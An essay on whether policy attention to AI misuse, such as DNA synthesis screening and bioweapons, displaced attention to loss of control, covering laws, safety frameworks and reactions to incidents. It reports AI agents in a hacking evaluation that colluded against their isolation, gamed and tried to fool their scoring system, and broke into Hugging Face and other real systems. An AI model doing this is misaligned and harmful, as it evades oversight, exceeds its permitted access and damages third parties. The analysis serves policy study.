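Officials missed the 90-day deadline for a new screening framework by 15 months. Meanwhile, suppliers had to prepare for the stricter stage without knowing exactly what it would require. On 2 October, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the standard would change in eleven days and that the promised guidance had still not appeared.

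The White House finally issued the replacement on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it will work. Scientists with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides with software that NIST has checked, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse any job an approved screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.

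A scientist who breaks the policy's rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals who use only private money. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding, so suppliers who want those customers may decide to screen everybody. But a bioterrorist is unlikely to have federal funding, and NTI warns that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy, as Trump did with Biden's.

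Biosecurity campaigners still welcomed it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls it "a big step" but warns that the technology is changing. Scientists can now assemble genomes from very short fragments of DNA, and AI agents may learn to get orders past existing checks. This complicates a main argument for screening, that it works whether or not an attacker uses AI. Screening would still stop careless attackers, but its designers will have to keep improving it as AI improves.

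### Congress and the states

Only a law can cover private buyers nationwide. In January 2026, Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also create a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and have officials look for gaps in existing biosecurity rules. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill would apply to every supplier selling to American customers and provide for audits and simulated attacks.

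Cotton's announcement spoke of bad actors, dangerous pathogens and American leadership in biosecurity. These reasons would have made sense in 2006.

House members from both parties introduced their own bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as before the Committee on Energy and Commerce. By 12 November neither bill had become law. NTI urged the sponsors to combine the two bills and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced. The signatories of the June letter therefore seem unlikely to get their law before the present session ends.

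Some states have passed or proposed their own rules on synthetic DNA. California has had a law since 2022 on how its public universities buy it. AB 1864, introduced there in February 2026, would require screening more widely. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who also sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a screening bill in January 2025. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, welcomed California's effort in The Scientist but argued that customers could easily get around a patchwork of state laws. He wants one national standard instead.

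The federal bill imposes no requirements on AI developers. It has supporters in both parties, the backing of major suppliers and almost no organised opposition, but it has not passed. Mehta and Hopkins blame a Congress that enacts very few laws, along with partisan conflict and disputes over which committee is responsible. Broad agreement gives legislators fewer reasons to vote against a bill, but a committee chair still has to schedule the vote.

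Events may do more to create urgency. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says biosecurity had largely dropped off the administration's agenda until the ban on Fable and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face made officials take the risks of advanced AI, including biological ones, more seriously. This is one commentator's impression, but if it is right, an incident in which AI agents did something nobody had asked for helped revive a measure against human misuse.

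### What advocates have not obtained

No federal law requires AI companies to test whether their models help people make weapons. Amodei asked for compulsory tests in 2023, and in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed them as something Congress might consider. The agreement that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. Releasing a model doesn't require a federal licence, even if the model can provide detailed information about viruses.

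The state laws that do bind developers face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the administration or Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, American developers would lose their main legal duties on both catastrophic misuse and loss of control, though scientists with federal grants would still have to buy synthetic DNA from a certified supplier.

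## Whether attention moved away from loss of control and other risks

Official texts mention misuse more often than loss of control. People who accept the takeover argument might suspect that misuse gained at their expense, but there are at least three possible explanations:

- *Displacement*: work on misuse took attention, staff or money that would otherwise have gone to loss of control.
- *Groundwork*: worry about misuse created tests, institutes and legal powers that people later used for loss of control.
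- *Independent growth*: interest in each risk grew for its own reasons, and neither had much effect on the other.

They predict different things, especially about what happens when AI systems do something serious that nobody asked for.

| Hypothesis | Before an incident | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Less work on loss of control than there would otherwise have been | A slow response, because few people are prepared |
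| Groundwork | Bodies set up to deal with misuse start studying loss of control | Those bodies detect the problem or help to manage it |
| Independent growth | Work on loss of control continues however popular misuse is | Specialists in loss of control respond, with little help from work on misuse |

Attention to one risk displaces attention to another only if both compete for something that is hard to get more of, such as hearing days in a Senate committee. The number of researchers is less fixed, because a new worry can attract people and donors who would not otherwise have been involved with AI.

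Judging whether misuse drew attention away from loss of control also requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a laboratory has eight people working on loss of control and two on misuse, and two years later it has eight and twelve. The share working on loss of control has fallen from 80% to 40%, although nobody has left. If a biosecurity donor who would never have funded alignment research paid for the ten newcomers, the work on misuse displaced nothing. If the laboratory would otherwise have hired five of them to work on loss of control, misuse took five people from that work, even though its headcount never fell.

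### Frameworks, tests and budgets

AI companies' safety frameworks are a useful measure of attention because each company must choose which dangers to include. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, compared the three detailed frameworks that existed that August, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The frameworks covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that copy themselves or automate AI research.

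By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. Sorting the risks listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives these counts:

| Risk | Frameworks that name it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| AI that automates AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment, self-replication or advanced autonomy | 5 |
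| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |

All twelve frameworks cover some kind of misuse, and eight also cover automated AI research, a risk from the fourth row, or both. The number that do so rose, but the share fell from three out of three to eight out of twelve. The share fell because Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA published frameworks that covered neither kind of risk, not because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost interest. Nothing shows that Meta and the other three would have included loss of control if misuse had been less prominent.

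Automated research is also an ambiguous category. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's threshold for AI that could completely replace human researchers. Amazon's examples of the resulting harm are faster development of CBRN weapons and hacking methods, so the threshold is partly about misuse. A company may also name a risk without setting a threshold for it. The South Korean company Naver names loss of control, but its framework is not among the nine in which METR found capability thresholds.

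Several companies added sections on misalignment and self-replication during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If misuse were displacing loss of control, companies would probably have cut such sections. The first three frameworks already went beyond misuse such as weapons and hacking, so the additions are not good evidence that work on misuse laid the groundwork for covering other risks.

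Published benchmarks neglect both loss of control and misuse. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by their relevance to the EU's code of practice. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. On average, about 93% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned made-up answers or unreliable performance, leaving about 7% for weapons, hacking and everything else.

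These six benchmarks mostly test general knowledge, reasoning and bias. Prandi and colleagues did not include the specialist biology test that OpenAI and Anthropic both use, so their figures don't show how developers divide their safety testing.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews 102 evaluations relevant to loss of control. Of these, 87 recorded whether an agent went beyond its task or broke its instructions, but only 43 recorded whether it stopped safely. A comparison with misuse would need a similar count of misuse evaluations, with dates for both sets.

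The EU code has given researchers a reason to measure both risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades models from nine developers. One of its tests for loss of control uses multiple-choice questions about whether a model wants power, resources or survival. As with Thorstad's questions to GPT-4o, a model could give reassuring answers and still behave badly.

Academic output is also hard to compare. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases in September 2024 and identified 81 peer-reviewed papers mainly about existential risk from AI. That count excludes the blogs, books and commentaries where much of this debate takes place. Showing that misuse research displaced this work would also require a count of misuse papers over the same years.

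Figures on money are scarcer still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest groups working on loss of control. Between 2019 and 2023, its annual spending ranged from a high of $7.7 million in 2020 to a low of $5.4 million in 2022, before Amodei told senators about bioweapons. It projected $5.6 million for 2024. MIRI also had its own reasons for spending less, since it had scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. It had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019 because it hadn't needed one, so its budget doesn't show how much donors would have given it. Nor can one organisation's budget show how donors divided their money.

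Britain's AI Security Institute is a better test of whether official concern about misuse can help with loss of control. The announcement of its new name in February 2025 did not mention loss of control. But according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a timeline by 80,000 Hours, the institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, in 10 of 122 runs. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation that has considered loss of control the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Governments usually run cyber evaluations because they worry about hackers, and this one produced evidence about what AI agents do unasked. That fits the groundwork hypothesis, though it doesn't show how much the institute spends on alignment.

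Loss of control was already getting less attention than misuse before the debate about chatbots and bioweapons began. In an HSToday article, apparently from 2022, authors with links to American intelligence agencies wrote that experts were increasingly worried about misuse, especially hacking and disinformation. They added that issues of control were "not as prominent" but might prove equally or more dangerous. The bioweapons argument may have widened this existing gap in 2023.

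### "The watered-down version"

In 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy whose aim was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had advised the institute to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of respectable opinion and save its credibility. It declined, for three reasons:

- Many other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach. Many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but in public gave "the watered-down version of the message".
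- Audiences know when somebody is manipulating them, and have become numb to it.
- A pragmatic message would not motivate measures as drastic as the ones MIRI wanted.

The third reason could support the displacement hypothesis. MIRI fears that ordinary political bargaining will reduce most legislation to ineffective compromises. It thinks legislators will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned, smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, including their children. A senator who has heard only about bioterrorists might vote for DNA screening, think he has dealt with AI, and move on. This example extrapolates from MIRI's strategy, which doesn't mention misuse, but MIRI did object when four senators left loss of control out of their framework.

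In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for general readers. It argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. If they are right, keeping such a system away from terrorists would save nobody, because a well-meaning company would lose control of it too. Safeguards against misuse could make things worse by reassuring people that it was safe to continue developing it.

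The complaint about watering down applies only to people who hide what they believe. A biologist who fears AI-assisted bioweapons but doubts that machines will take over isn't watering anything down when she talks only about bioweapons. Amodei came fairly close to hiding his beliefs in 2023, when he put misuse first partly because long-term risks might sound like science fiction, but he also told the senators that autonomous systems might one day threaten all of humanity.

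MIRI also saw itself as filling a gap left by more pragmatic groups. If that is right, the groups could reach different people, and the two messages together might attract more attention than either would alone. One message is more likely to displace the other when the groups compete for the same minister's time.

A LessWrong reader commenting on MIRI's strategy objected to Yudkowsky's claim that it is easier to predict where AI development will end than what will happen along the way. The reader thought this reversed the usual pattern in forecasting and looked like a way to avoid being proved wrong. Another reader answered that we can reasonably predict the climate in 2100 but not the weather in two months. This is a fair reply in principle, but climate scientists can test their models against past climates, and there is no past superintelligence to study. If MIRI's message is harder to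 test than a claim about what chatbots can teach novices, some officials may prefer the misuse argument for that reason, even if nobody has toned down their warnings.

### Catastrophe and present harms

Other critics think talk of any AI catastrophe, whether caused by terrorists or by machines, distracts from the harm AI already does. Bareis and colleagues make this complaint about existential risk. In the 81 papers, they found many bold claims with little support and few discussions of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They call for more attention to how societies use AI now. Their examples of neglected problems include monopolies, dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

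They also argue that warnings of extinction have already influenced policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated such a warning to the European Parliament. A year later Bengio began chairing a group drafting the EU's code of practice. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required safety testing for models that did not yet exist. These examples show that the warnings reached powerful people, but not that anybody spent less on addressing present harms as a result.

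One of their examples is hard to believe. They suggest that Vice President Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped make existential risk central to American policy. But Vance's administration ended the requirement to report self-replication tests, and the mandate it gave its AI testing centre doesn't mention loss of control.

Britain's decision that its renamed institute would not focus on bias is better evidence for the complaint. The institute explicitly put crime and security ahead of a present harm, which is close to a documented case of concern about one risk displacing concern about another, though ministers might have dropped bias anyway to please the Trump administration. The latest *International AI Safety Report* also narrowed its scope, but this is weaker evidence because the change was partly meant to avoid overlap with a UN panel.

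Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are one reply to the complaint, though only as far as individual readers are concerned.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, offers another reply. He argues that present and structural harms might themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. His argument has three steps:

1. AI will cause several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to weapons, accidents and unemployment.
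2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined damage will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

For example, years of disinformation might destroy trust in health officials just before someone releases a virus developed with AI's help. The virus would then kill many more people than it would have if the public still followed those officials' advice.

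Bales assumes that no single group dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agents pursue their goals without limit. An AGI sceptic might still doubt his assumption that AI will match or exceed humans at an increasing range of tasks. But Bales's argument doesn't require an AI that tries to take over, and he treats disinformation and inequality as part of the catastrophe rather than a distraction from it.

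Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve more study. His argument depends mostly on the second and third steps, and societies have survived several simultaneous crises before. Even if he is right, a government with one team of AI specialists would still have to decide whether to assign them to viruses or disinformation first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by having tens of thousands of AI agents try to break into practice targets. By accident, about a third of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying. According to 80,000 Hours, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and began working together on how to cheat.

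The agents soon found a way to cheat but expected the scoring system to catch them, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, where they believed they would find useful information. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took full control of one, but did no major damage. Most of the agents stopped on 12 July for reasons nobody has explained, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't discover its role until about 19 July, after other agents had broken into one of its computing clusters.

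*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes observers who called the attack on Hugging Face the first real-world case of loss of control. Whether they are right depends on the definition. The agents clearly acted outside human control. But if the term also requires that people can't readily regain control, the attack was at most a mild case, since Hugging Face shut the agents out within days. It is still worrying that Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

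The attack supports some parts of the takeover argument more than others. Nobody told the agents to attack a real company, and they took control of computers because this helped with another goal. Proponents of instrumental convergence predict this kind of behaviour. But the goal was to do well on a test, and the damage was far less than Carlsmith's trillion dollars. Thorstad could still reasonably ask why we should expect agents that cheat on a test to go on to disempower humanity.

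The agents were also taking a test of a dangerous capability that human hackers could exploit. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests so that it could measure what they were able to do, but it did not adequately monitor what the agents did with that ability. This could be seen as displacement within a single company, which thought too much about what attackers might do with a model and too little about what the model might do on its own. Carelessness explains it equally well, since good monitoring would also have helped against human intruders.

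There were other cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents in which its models had left a test environment and intruded on real companies. Independent researchers later found that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, using it to share answers.

### The political response

The response to loss of control began almost immediately, which suggests that work on misuse had not left everyone unprepared for it. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown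 or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

MIRI asked governments and companies in 2024 to create such an "off-switch", calling this a less dramatic request than a worldwide shutdown. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which made the bill topical, began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

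On 28 July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking the American government to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The letter was about AI that speeds up AI research, which is much closer to Good's intelligence explosion than to bioterrorism. Some signatories had worried about this for years, so their signing isn't evidence that the attack changed their minds. The attack may have made them more willing to speak publicly, or made the letter more likely to get attention.

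In September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Altman agreed. In 2023 Amodei had told senators that dangers such as loss of control were hard to make policy about because they were so abstract and distant, but by September, after several months of incidents, he evidently no longer thought so.

OpenAI's response was partly about hacking. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, reports that the company strengthened its safeguards because of growing risks from models with powerful cyber capabilities. In late August, more than 100 companies also signed a non-binding call for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks. Defences against cyberattacks can help whether a criminal or an AI agent started the attack, so these measures don't show which risk the companies feared more.

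Congress held OpenAI to account more directly. Thirty House Democrats sent the company 23 questions, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would ban superintelligence outright. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the ban covers two kinds of AI:

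- AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields.
- AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

The first kind is close to AGI, but the second depends only on what a system can do. People who think general intelligence is a confused idea could therefore still understand that half of the ban, though many of them would expect it never to apply.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Later that month, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* describes the accord as relying mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors.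 The auditors could examine either misuse or loss of control. Concern about loss of control, like concern about misuse, led the federal government to a voluntary agreement before any law.

The government could already use export controls to stop a model. In June, according to Lawfare, the administration had used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. Lawfare also quotes a description of these controls as a "de facto kill switch" with serious due-process problems. Governments use export controls to keep technology from foreign adversaries, but the same power might stop a model that its developer can't control. The controls therefore provide some groundwork for dealing with loss of control, though they existed long before worries about chatbots.

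Specialists in loss of control were also ready to help. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, spent six days investigating the attack and published a 91-page report. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not legally required to disclose so much detail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises the institute ran in April and June 2025, in which participants responded to an imaginary loss of control at an AI company. The exercises showed that monitoring lagged well behind what models could do. This kind of work had continued while officials talked mainly about misuse, as one would expect if the two fields grew independently. There might have been more of it without the interest in misuse, but these examples can't show how much more.

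In a mid-September YouGov poll, half of Americans were also concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Without results for the same question from before July, we cannot tell how much the attack contributed.

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills. The new majority has not settled how to handle AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that some incoming committee leaders opposed a special House panel on AI because they wanted to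 protect their own committees' powers. Misuse, loss of control and data centres do compete for committee time.

### Did AGI sceptics change their minds?

Marcus told Brangham and Norris in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that the attack was "alarming" and that AI systems were becoming more powerful. But he still thought they were "fundamentally not actually that smart" and couldn't understand an instruction such as not to harm people. He was most alarmed by how little OpenAI had supervised its agents.

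This is close to his 2023 warning about mediocre AI with too much access, and the attack gave him an example of what he already believed. His remedy had changed, though. In 2023 he asked what, if anything, people could do about criminals and terrorists. Now he wanted compulsory industry standards for monitoring and containing agents, and criminal liability for companies that cause harm by ignoring them. Such rules are easier to propose when the problem is a company's own mistakes than when it is a terrorist.

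Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejected the idea of loss of control altogether. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her objection that people were mistaking a faulty reward in a task OpenAI had set for autonomy. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she says that talk of rogue machines benefits OpenAI by making the company look less to blame and its products look more powerful.

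Her point about responsibility is a good one, since better precautions would probably have prevented the attack. But it doesn't rule out loss of control, because a company can be negligent and still lose control of its system. Many proponents of the takeover argument also expect the trouble to start with a faulty reward, like the one that led an agent to put a bucket over its head instead of watering tomatoes.

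Others also preferred explanations that didn't depend on what the agents wanted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that are hard to avoid in complex, tightly connected systems. The mathematician Ann Dooms, quoted by her university, VUB in Brussels, was unimpressed by a podcaster's account of successive "AI civilisations" among the agents.

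Marcus's response suggests that AGI sceptics can come to support rules against loss of control without accepting the takeover argument. He and 80,000 Hours disagree about how intelligent the agents were, yet both want companies to be much better at preventing such attacks. Khlaaf could support the monitoring Marcus wants as ordinary engineering practice, even if she would never call the problem loss of control. The views of a few public critics don't show what most sceptics think, however, and nobody appears to have surveyed researchers before and after the attack.
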